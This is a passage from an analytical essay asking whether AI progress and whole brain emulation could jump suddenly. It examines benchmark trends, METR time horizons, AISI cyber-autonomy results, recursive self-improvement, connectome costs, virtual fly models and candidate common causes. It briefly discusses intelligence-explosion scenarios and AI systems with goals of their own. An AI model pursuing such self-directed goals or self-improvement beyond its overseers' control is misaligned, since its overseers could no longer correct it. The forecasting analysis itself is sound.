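Another problem with the FrontierMath comparison is that the test changed. After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI published a corrected version of Tier 4 in June 2026, with 43 problems instead of the original 50. If a fifth of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 80%, and correcting those answers raises its score to 100%. Nobody has shown that corrections account for much of the rise from 5% to 98%, and they could hardly account for most of it, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

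ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on the harness, the software that shows the model the test and carries out its decisions. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the standard harness and 99.9% under another, which ARC Prize says used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. That 37-point difference is larger than the gain from Opus 5 to Astra under the standard harness, so comparing July's 30% with September's 99.9% more than doubles the apparent gain. The higher score is still evidence of what Astra can do with good supporting software. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that such a score measures the complete system, which is what customers use.

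Some achievements can't be measured on a scale. In late November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as an example of an unsolved problem that might have a short answer. This would be an extraordinary result, but a proof either exists or doesn't, so there is no earlier trend for it to exceed.

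### Cyber attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long a cyber-security task models can complete by themselves, with length again measured by the time a person would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length was doubling every 8 months according to a November 2025 estimate, and every 4.7 months according to a February 2026 estimate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether this is the start of a new, faster trend.

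If one of these models could handle tasks ten times as long as the 4.7-month doubling trend predicted, it would be about 16 months ahead of the trend, because ten times is about 3.3 doublings. To be ten years ahead, it would have to handle tasks almost 50 million times as long as predicted.

AISI also tests models on simulated attacks against whole networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

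This is another all-or-nothing task. If its 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a 30% success rate would require 96.3% reliability per step, and a 60% success rate 98.4%. The first completions are therefore compatible with fairly steady improvement in the separate skills. Each model made only ten attempts, so the difference between them could also be luck.

### METR's time horizons

METR applies a similar idea to software work in general. Its researchers record how long people take to complete each task, test a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February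 2026.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which had appeared two months earlier. METR's doubling time since late 2024 is about 4.2 months, so Opus 4.6 was roughly two months ahead of that trend. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, which is equivalent to about 16 months of progress at the same rate. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact.

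The difficulty is that the best models now solve many of the longest tasks. A simplified version of METR's curve shows why this matters:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + task length / horizon)

A model with a horizon of 50 hours would complete 76% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 100 hours would complete 86%. If the suite had ten such tasks, the two models would differ by about one success. An error in scoring one task could therefore double or halve the estimated horizon.

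METR had already tried to fix this with an update in January 2026, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports raised the number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. By the spring, the best models had reached the limit again, and Globaia notes that METR flags measurements above 16 hours as less reliable. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter and so stays within the range of the tasks for longer. But it comes from the same fitted curve, so it is not an independent check.

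The only complete solution is to write longer tasks and pay people to do them, which takes longer as models improve. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Other critics doubt that the horizons mean much at any length. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but thinks it is a mistake to rate a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer can score every task, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that the human times come from a small and biased sample. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do any 12-hour job. They are less of a problem when comparing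 two models on the same tasks, but an ability that matters mainly in messier work could jump without affecting METR's graph.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview off trend?

These problems matter most for Mythos Preview. METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, with a doubling every 4.2 months, gives about 17 hours by April. Mythos Preview could therefore have been on trend or years ahead of it. Someone who shares Marcus's objection would not treat the graph as evidence either way.

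AISI's cyber results are the best evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead. But GPT-5.5, from another company, also exceeded AISI's cyber trends, and it scored 158.7 on the Epoch index in April, slightly below the 160.1 that the index's trend predicted. This suggests that the leap was mostly in cyber skills rather than general ability. Epoch AI has no index score for Mythos Preview, but Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists it at 159.2 on Anthropic's version of the index, which uses a different scale. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's scale, half a point above the trend.

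METR published a report on 5 November 2026 that includes models Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, largely to human researchers using it as an assistant, and sees some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

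In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says the public models alone could be explained by a single step up at Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) He had always been sceptical of that explanation, and thinks the internal models rule it out. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* similarly describes a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. On this reading, Mythos Preview was an early point on a faster trend and not much of a jump by itself.

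This can be consistent with Epoch AI's straight line because Epoch AI follows the best model from any company, whereas METR looked at one company that had been behind. In Epoch AI's data, the scores of Anthropic's best public models rose by about 13 points a year between June 2024 and September 2025. From then until Fable 5 in June 2026, they rose by about 22 points a year, or 18 if we measure to Opus 5 in July. Anthropic began that faster period about five points below the frontier trend and had caught up by June, so it could speed up for nine months without the frontier doing so. Now that it has caught up, continuing at that rate would speed up the frontier too, and Fable 5.2 may be the first sign of this.

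Combined figures can also show an acceleration that is absent from their components. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's own growth had.

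### How much warning a trend gives

Someone watching these series should notice an acceleration fairly quickly. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the method behind the Epoch index reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Accelerations may be harder to detect in real data, because the simulations assumed that progress sped up at a single moment, and Epoch AI notes that real accelerations might be more continuous. The most capable models may also be missing from public data. The three unreleased Anthropic models in METR's report finished training between July and October 2026, so a jump inside a company could be months old before it appears on a public index.

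OpenAI has suggested tracking its models' text-prediction error during training, and has asked other companies to publish the same figure. This measure would give earlier information and would be hard to distort with a new harness. But overall error would be a poor warning of a jump in capability that depends on gaining one missing skill.

Smooth progress so far is also strong evidence against frequent large jumps but hardly any evidence against rare ones. Epoch AI counts 17 models that led the index between GPT-4 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, and none was close to ten years early. If each new record had a one in six chance of being a jump that large, the chance of seeing none in 17 would be about 5%. If each had a one in 50 chance, it would be 71%.

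These calculations assume that future models are drawn from the same process as past ones, which would be false if there were a hidden threshold. In the bicycle factory, nobody could have predicted the jump from past output alone, but someone who had counted the spare wheels and knew about the new press could have.

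## Laboratory progress in emulating animal brains

Researchers can measure progress on each component of brain emulation separately. They know how much brain tissue they have scanned, how well the scans translate into working models, and roughly how much hardware the models need. Zanichelli and colleagues find that all three have improved a great deal since 2008, but that a shortage of data now limits the models more fundamentally than hardware or algorithms do.

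### The falling cost of wiring diagrams

A connectome is a map of the connections between the neurons in a nervous system. To make one, researchers image slices of preserved tissue with an electron microscope, software traces the neurons, and people proofread the result. The first connectome, of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 after about 15 years of work. It cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. By late 2025 the field had got this far:

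| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Largest recordings of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete maps of adult brains | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons |
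| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under 0.0001% | Tiny regions, in hospital patients |

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons.

At $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. Max Schons, the report's project leader, calculates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that mapping a brain for about a billion dollars would require a price of $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. Between 1986 and 2024 the price halved about every five years. At that rate, it would reach $10 in about 17 years and one cent in almost 70.

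A recent advance may have broken this trend. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would need $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Two years later Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that has learned what real neurons look like and reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total cost would fall by a factor of between 25 and 38:

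low estimate: (0.2 + 7) / (0.2 + 7/80) ≈ 25

high estimate: (0.3 + 21) / (0.3 + 21/80) ≈ 38

That is more than 20 years of progress at the old rate, which AI Impacts would count as a moderate discontinuity. The calculation is rough, because the old trend compares different animals and nobody has yet proofread a whole mouse brain this way. But it shows that one component of emulation can improve suddenly without making emulations themselves any better.

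Schons now expects the first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Multiplying by about a thousand for a human brain gives around $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that.

### Recordings of living brains

Since a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly or quickly one neuron affects another, researchers set these values by adjusting a model until its activity matches recordings from a living brain. The largest recordings measure about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons puts the requirement at 200 measurements a second from every neuron, which is 14 billion a second for a whole mouse brain and 17.2 trillion for a human brain. So the recording rate has to increase 700-fold for the mouse and 860,000-fold for the human.

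Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording to remain extremely difficult in mammals because microscopes can't see far into living tissue and electrodes damage it. Researchers can, however, slice a dead brain and image it for years. The group therefore proposes learning the rules by which structure determines function in small animals, then applying those rules to scans of larger ones.

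The most useful data for emulating a brain are recordings of neural activity and a map of the wiring from the same animal, but few such datasets exist. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva while it responded to images and other stimuli, then scanned its brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026.

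### Forty years with the worm

The worm C. elegans is the clearest evidence that a wiring diagram and adequate hardware are not enough to emulate a brain. Nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of its roughly 300 neurons. Schons estimates that a single 1980s chip could run 2,000 simple model neurons. That seems too high given his own figure of at least a million operations per second per neuron, but even at that rate, ordinary computers have been able to run 300 neurons for decades.

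OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a virtual worm that can crawl. Its simulated neurons drove the body, but they received no sensory feedback from it. A later model, BAAIWorm, added this feedback and reproduced the worm's zigzag movement. Real worms also learn to associate smells with food, change how they search when food runs out, and sleep.

Worms are difficult to emulate partly because their neurons also communicate outside synapses. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can spread between cells and change how they behave. Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons with light and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs in the worm's head. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring. A crawling worm also bends so much that software loses track of its neurons.

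This is a hardware overhang that has lasted for decades without causing a jump. The missing component is knowledge of how the neurons behave, which researchers have been acquiring gradually.

### What the virtual flies can do

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a very simple model in which each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses determines the strength of a connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, although the researchers had fitted only one constant by trial and error.

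In March 2026 the head of the start-up Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking to food, cleaning its antennae and eating. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest achievement. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passed simulated tastes and touches to Shiu's brain model, then read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, carried out the movements. Eon's team set by hand how strongly each command affected the controllers. The visual activity in the video had little influence on behaviour, and the model largely left out learning.

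The brain model also lacked the roughly 15,000 neurons of the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which coordinate its legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) argues that a short script could have replaced the whole brain and produced much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that University of Washington researchers made a related point by connecting a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. A walking fly is therefore weak evidence that its brain model is right if training accounts for most of the walking. The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control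 in Fruit Fly* (2026), which builds the fly's own connectome into a walking controller, and to the videos of virtual flies playing computer games that spread online that September. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) found that most of the demonstrations with available code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

Two later preprints are better tests because they include the nerve cord, leave the connectome untrained, and compare it with shuffled versions. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 pathways with known functions against success criteria set beforehand, and seven passed. When the network was put in a virtual body, the fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources in nine arenas. It reached 18% when the neurons' partners were shuffled, and 2% when the original leg commands were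 replayed with the senses switched off.

In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt a published loop of this kind and found that a hand-written rule did the steering. The network supplied only one number, for how attractive or unpleasant the odour was. Shuffling the wiring can therefore stop the navigation by spoiling that number, even if the wiring itself doesn't compute how to find an odour. In Muñoz Arias's own simulations, an odour source 15 millimetres away did not steer either of the two connectomes tested.

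The wiring produced several simpler behaviours without an engineered controller. Sugar made the fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats through, in all five runs with each connectome. Its legs also resisted a push, and this reflex persisted through 39 of 40 changes to the artificial muscles and motors. But neither connectome enabled the fly to hold itself upright, walk on six legs or stay stable in flight without a controller.

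### Evidence on copying without understanding

These results count against the strongest form of the argument that a copied brain does nothing until it is complete. Incomplete fly models already reproduce parts of the fly's behaviour, and correcting one error can restore one pathway. For example, a neuron called the giant fibre makes a startled fly jump. In Minnick and colleagues' model, it had no effect on the jump muscle's neuron because the connectome leaves out the electrical connection between them. When they added that connection by hand, the signal got through.

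A systematic error in the same model had a wider effect. In a real fly, an odour activates 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which store memories of smells. In the model, it activated about 68% of them, almost regardless of the odour, and the activity continued after the odour was gone. The researchers reduced one class of connections to 15% of its original strength, and the typical share of active cells fell to about 7%. They could correct this seizure-like state only because others had measured how many of the cells respond in living flies, and nobody has such a measurement for most human circuits.

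Behaviours that require coordination may still emerge only once all the necessary parts work together. A feeding reflex needs one pathway, while walking needs sensors, leg circuits and balance. A human emulation might recognise words or move a virtual hand long before it could plan a week's work.

### Why a fixed model can't learn

Shiu's and Eon's models never change the strength of a connection. Suppose a neuron's response to an odour is

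response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is the activity of an input neuron and each w is the strength of its connection. If an odour precedes an electric shock a hundred times, an animal learns to avoid it. In the model, the same odour produces the same x values, and the w values are fixed, so the response is the same as before the first shock. Activity that continues for a while can act as a short-term memory, but when it dies away there is no trace left.

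An emulation therefore needs rules for changing the connections, known as plasticity, as well as rules for how neurons fire. A simple one is

change in w = −learning rate × dopamine × x

In the fly's smell-memory circuit, the chemical dopamine signals that something important has happened. If it arrives while an input is active, that input's connection weakens. Minnick and colleagues used a rule of this kind, and the trained fly turned away from an odour it had previously approached.

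Learning was specific to the trained odour only after the overactive Kenyon cells were corrected. Before that, training weakened the response to a second odour as much as to the first, however different the two were. Afterwards, the response to an odour that shared no receptor types with the trained one fell by only 13% to 28% as much. So an error in how neurons fire can also make an otherwise reasonable learning rule fail.

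This was one rule in one of the best-studied circuits in any animal. A human brain changes its connections over seconds, hours and weeks, and grows new ones, in ways that differ between cell types. Electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so researchers can't use it to image the same synapse before and after learning. A 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and measuring how they change. It estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many are necessary.

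According to the same memo, small errors in these rules would probably act somewhat like long-term drug use, leaving a recognisable person whose learning and emotions gradually go wrong. An emulation with no plasticity might behave sensibly for seconds or minutes, perhaps long enough to answer a question, but it couldn't learn a new job.

### Hardware for a human emulation

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). They simulated about five minutes of activity at 1/120 of real-time speed. They had guessed the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, at most a fifth of the real number. The run shows that computers can simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone can emulate a human brain.

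*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025, report website) estimates that emulating a human brain requires 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10^19 operations per second. Moving data in and out of memory and between chips is a bigger obstacle than the calculations.

The 2026 memo starts from a more detailed version of the same analysis, with five compartments per neuron. An emulation at this level of detail would need about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips if arithmetic were the only limit. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program can avoid most of this work by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives. The limit is then the memory needed to store the synapses. The memo estimates that one emulation, including plasticity, would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. Its lower figures seem to depend on compressing the data, since 3 petabytes alone would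 fill the memory of 37,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

At $2 per chip per hour, running the emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a skilled human worker. By the memo's estimate, the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 totaled about 18 million H100-equivalents, enough to run 450 to 1,800 emulations.

A late scan may not bring a hardware surplus, even though hardware keeps improving while scientists work on the brain. Suppose the first emulation arrives in 2048 and would have cost $40,000 an hour to run in 2026. It would cost about $20 an hour, a tenth as much as the worker, if computing prices halve every two years, but almost $900 an hour if they halve every four.

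Surplus hardware could run more copies of an emulation, but it may not easily make one think a thousand times faster. A simulation has to update every neuron about every tenth of a millisecond, and the chips must exchange signals each time. The memo estimates that current connections between chips limit emulations to about five times human speed.

These copies would also compete with AI. About 20,000 H100s could run one emulation or, by the memo's estimate, 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current frontier model. Unless an employer specifically needs a human mind, the emulation would have to be far better than the AI to justify its cost.

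### Expected dates

Schons thinks an accurate model of a fish or fly brain is possible within three to eight years for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these budgets and dates optimistic. He says costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

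His estimate for a human brain assumes that scanning gets cheaper, since it is below the $100 billion he gives for a first human connectome at current equipment prices. It is also for a generic brain assembled from many people's data. Whole brain emulation in the strict sense means copying one person's memories and personality, which would take longer.

Some companies promise much faster progress. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. But no mouse connectome exists, and a major American project aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Eon might produce a mouse model on schedule, but it is very unlikely to have the data for a faithful copy.

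According to the 2026 memo, AGI will come first, probably within five to ten years, and human emulation several years later. AI could design experiments and take over proofreading, but cultured neurons would still need one to three months to mature. Researchers would then have to test the method on mice, and prepare and scan a human brain. The memo estimates that even if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow, the remaining work would take six months with good luck and more realistically over a year. Schons also doubts that AI could speed up every step, since so many depend on handling tissue.

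### Would smaller brains give warning?

Forty years of failure to emulate the worm may be weak evidence about emulating the human brain. A reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that each neuron in a tiny brain has its own job, whereas larger brains depend more on the overall pattern of connections. Muñoz Arias found some support for this in the fly. Feeding still worked after he shuffled connections among neurons of the same type, but failed when he shuffled them regardless of type. A generic human emulation might therefore tolerate many small wiring errors, although a particular person's memories probably would not survive them.

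A mouse would be a much better test, because its brain has a cortex and many of the same cell types as ours. If a virtual mouse could learn a new maze, remember it the next day and react normally to a drug, researchers would have solved much of the translation problem for humans. They would still need to scan a human brain, which has about 1,200 times as many neurons. The memo estimates that scanning it in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, which would be hard to hide.

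Emulations of smaller animal brains should give years of warning to anyone who follows the research, even if emulations do almost no useful cognitive work until a human one can learn and remain stable for days. Early human emulations that work for a few minutes would make the jump less abrupt, but they might appear only shortly before the complete one. The warning could also be shorter if AI had already automated most of the research, since the time between a convincing mouse emulation and a human one might then shrink from more than a decade to a few months.

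## Whether one explanation covers both routes

In 2014, several people replied to Grace by suggesting a possible common cause of jumps in AI and emulation, and later work suggests others. A convincing explanation has to apply to both routes and show why they might jump when ordinary technologies rarely do.

### How unlikely is a coincidence?

Suppose that nothing connects the two routes. If 32% of technologies jump, which was AI Impacts' loose upper bound, the chance that both routes do is

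0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 10%

Sempere's lower estimate of 8% gives

0.08 × 0.08 ≈ 0.6%

If both routes did jump, our confidence in a shared explanation would depend heavily on the base rate of jumps. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that some shared feature makes both routes jump, and otherwise treat them as independent. After seeing both jump, we should be about 95% confident in the shared feature if the base rate is 8%, but only about 52% confident if it is 32%.

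These figures are for two actual jumps, neither of which has been observed yet. Grace had noticed that people expected jumps on both routes, and such expectations could be common even if jumps are rare. If writers predicted a jump for half of the future technologies they discussed, and their predictions were unconnected, they would predict jumps on both routes a quarter of the time. The predictions may also be connected, since one persuasive author can influence what people expect of both routes.

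Real jumps on the two routes would not be fully independent, because whichever route succeeds first raises the trend that the other has to beat. Two jumps on a broad metric are therefore less likely than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests, unless a common cause makes both more likely.

### Waiting for a last component

Emulation needs scanning, translation and simulation together, so one of them will clearly be the last to be ready. In human-designed AI, the last component would be a missing idea. Bostrom had written that somebody could in principle program a self-improving AI on an ordinary personal computer, whereas emulation needed instruments that did not exist. In the *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* thread, a reader called leplen defended this contrast, arguing that a theorist with a brilliant insight can start writing the paper tomorrow, while an experimentalist must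 first apply for money to buy equipment.

Another reader, kgalias, asked why AI should need one clever insight rather than a long programme of work, as emulation does. The person who replied accepted that designing an AI might take "a large series of clever insights". That makes a jump much less likely, because each insight can bring its own small improvement.

AI researchers still disagree about whether a major idea is missing. The news site Cybernews polled 103 of them in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental discovery, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The poll was small, and 22.3% thought AGI already existed, so respondents probably meant different things by the term. A fundamental discovery could also occur without a sudden jump in progress. The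 transformer was a major idea, but its advantage seems to have grown gradually as developers bought more hardware.

Needing a last component also does not distinguish these routes from ordinary technologies, since every machine has some part that its inventors get working last. Finishing that part causes a jump only if poor versions of it are useless, or if the other parts have become much better in the meantime.

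Emulation may meet one of these conditions, but human-designed AI mostly doesn't, because developers have been able to use more hardware in place of better ideas. Christiano remarked in the same thread that deep learning in 2014 was far more capable than in 1999 but contained few new theoretical insights. The last-component explanation therefore covers both routes only if Byrnes, or someone with a similar view, is right about a missing algorithm.

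### Building something without understanding it

In his reply to Grace, Christiano suggested a more interesting possible explanation. Before people build a machine that does something, they normally build one that almost does it, and they understand why it almost works. Intelligence might be an exception, because it may be very hard to tell what a nearly human-level mind is doing, even for someone who built it or can watch it think.

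Christiano thought this could lead to surprises on both routes. With AI, he was less concerned about very fast technical progress than about developers not realising how far they had come. He left open in the thread whether intelligence was special in this way, or whether thinking so was a mistake that would become obvious as AI approached human level.

This explanation fits both routes well, since people can train a neural network, and might copy a brain, without a theory of intelligence. But people often use things they don't understand, and only some of those things bring sudden progress. Doctors prescribed penicillin for years before anyone knew how it killed bacteria, and AI Impacts found no sudden drop in syphilis deaths when it arrived. Physicists still have no agreed theory of how ceramic superconductors work, yet the discovery of these materials abruptly raised the record temperature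 for superconductivity.

People can build a worse version of a mechanism first, even if they don't understand how it works. Companies have released a long series of language models that were near misses, most of them only a little better than the last, and researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside them. Christiano described people building the near miss and understanding it at the same time, but with language models the near misses came first.

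Whether people are surprised therefore depends more on how well they can measure a system than on how well they understand it. Grace made a similar point about creating AI by simulated evolution. Developers would choose which programs survived by testing their intelligence, so they would have a decent idea of how capable the programs were at any time. Another reader doubted that the tests would be precise enough.

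Gaps in measurement are still the main way Christiano's explanation could be right. A developer can miss an ability that no test covers, and an emulation project can miss an error in a circuit that nobody has recorded in a living brain. Such gaps would make an advance on either route more surprising, but not larger.

### Workers that anyone can copy

An AI system and an emulation are both software, so an employer with enough hardware could copy one capable worker thousands of times. This would be new, because ordinary software is just as easy to copy but can't do the whole of a person's job, and each person who can do it takes about twenty years to raise and educate.

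In the 2014 thread, Grace observed that Google could do almost any economically productive activity better than she could, which might make it a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. If so, Good's argument for an intelligence explosion seems to imply that companies should design better companies, which should design still better ones. SilentCal, another reader, pointed out that consulting firms already study how to run businesses, and no explosion has followed.

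The writer Gwern Branwen replied that companies cannot copy themselves accurately, because they consist of people and paper and have nothing like source code. He added that if a company found a way to improve itself, its managers and employees would take much of the gain. Someone mentioned franchises, but Gwern thought these worked only for a few simple businesses such as fast food. He thought Good's loop might be possible if a company could consist of reliable programs instead of people.

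AI and emulation would both remove the first obstacle but might not remove the second, since a copied person could be as self-interested as the original and an AI might have goals of its own. That fits Shulman's suggestion that groups of emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for each other would have an advantage.

MK's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) reports on a 2026 paper by more than 20 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argue that when AI reaches expert level at AI research, one developer could command the equivalent of millions of leading human researchers. They consider automated AI research the most likely source of an intelligence explosion, partly because developers can put an improved system to work soon after creating it.

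Both routes therefore share the ability to be copied, which separates them from most other technologies. But copying explains fast growth better than it explains jumps because, as AI Impacts argued, it can amplify a jump but can hardly start one.

### Intelligence acting on itself

Cyan, another participant in the thread, suggested that the discontinuity comes from intelligence acting to increase itself. He illustrated this with a partial evaluator, a programming tool that becomes much more powerful when people apply it to itself. The tool takes a program and some of its input and produces a specialised version of the program that no longer needs that input. Given an interpreter, which runs code written in some language, and a program in that language, it produces a compiled version of the program. Given itself and an interpreter, it produces a compiler. Given itself twice, it produces a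 tool that turns any interpreter into a compiler.

Grace asked how this could explain a jump to the first good emulation. Emulations might go on to improve themselves, but that feedback could begin only after the jump had happened.

Cyan answered by comparing the state of a brain to a program, and physics to the interpreter that runs it. People who make an emulation build the relevant physics into software, so the program can run outside a skull. They are using intelligence to change how intelligence runs. Cyan meant that he expected a single large jump when this first succeeded, not that feedback would speed up progress.

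Grace then asked why using intelligence on this problem should cause a jump when using it on other problems doesn't. Cyan suggested that the solution immediately affects how people can use intelligence. She replied that this effect also comes only after the emulations are running. In his final summary, Cyan wrote that both routes involve work on a critical aspect of intelligence, with AI designers trying to understand the abstract computation behind it and emulation researchers working on the physics that carries it out.

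Grace made the stronger argument. Cyan identified a subject that the two routes share, but he did not explain why work on it should progress in one large step. Schools, writing and computers have also changed how people use their intelligence, and all of them developed gradually.

One way around Grace's objection is that AI could speed up emulation research before any emulation exists. But then AI would be helping emulation, and a jump in emulation would no longer need a separate explanation.

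Even where a feedback loop exists, it may be too weak to sustain itself. Christiano made this point about Google, which might be 100 times better than its founders at creating companies as successful as itself and still not create even one. If the founders had a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating their success, Google would create 0.1 such companies on average. Those would create 0.01, and the loop would die out after producing about 0.11 companies in total.

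### Borrowing from evolution

Emulation copies a design that evolution already produced. Current AI may do something similar less directly, because language models learn from text written by people with evolved brains. This is an inference from how developers train these models, and it was not among the reasons Grace had heard for expecting a jump in AI.

Estimates in the thread indicate how much work borrowing might save. Bostrom estimated that repeating evolution's search for intelligence would take a year on a computer performing 10^30 to 10^40 operations per second. Christiano guessed that success would be worth about $500 billion, enough to rent roughly 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year, which together would perform about 10^20 operations per second. This falls short by a factor of 10^10 to 10^20. At the rate hardware was then improving, 35 years of progress would reduce the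 gap by a factor of only about 10^5.

Christiano thought the computation required could be much lower. Neural networks learn by calculating how each parameter affects the error, whereas evolution makes random changes and keeps those that work. He thought the first method might be 10^10 times as efficient, enough to close the gap at the low end of Bostrom's range. Still, a project that starts from finished brains or human writing can skip much of the search.

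Both routes begin with a working example of the goal, which few other technologies have, so this explanation does distinguish them. But borrowing from that example causes a jump only if developers have to borrow everything at once. They can train a language model on any amount of text, and a model trained on less is usually worse but still useful. For language models, borrowing from people seems to have made progress easier without making it sudden.

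Copying human abilities also doesn't lead directly to superintelligence. An emulation would start with about the same abilities as the person it came from, and would need more speed, more copies or changes to its design to go far beyond human performance. A model that only imitates human writing has a similar problem. Byrnes expects the largest jump from a system that does not depend on imitation, so his argument conflicts with this explanation.

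### Did the same people choose both routes?

Perhaps a few authors were interested in abrupt change and wrote about the routes that promised it. Bostrom's book lists five routes to superintelligence, and the other three are biological improvement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. If people pay attention to whichever routes would jump, we should ask how likely it is that at least two of the five would. For five independent routes, that chance is

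1 − (1 − p)^5 − 5p(1 − p)^4

which is about 5% if p is 8% and about 51% if p is 32%. Two jumps chosen from five possibilities are much less surprising than two jumps on routes picked in advance.

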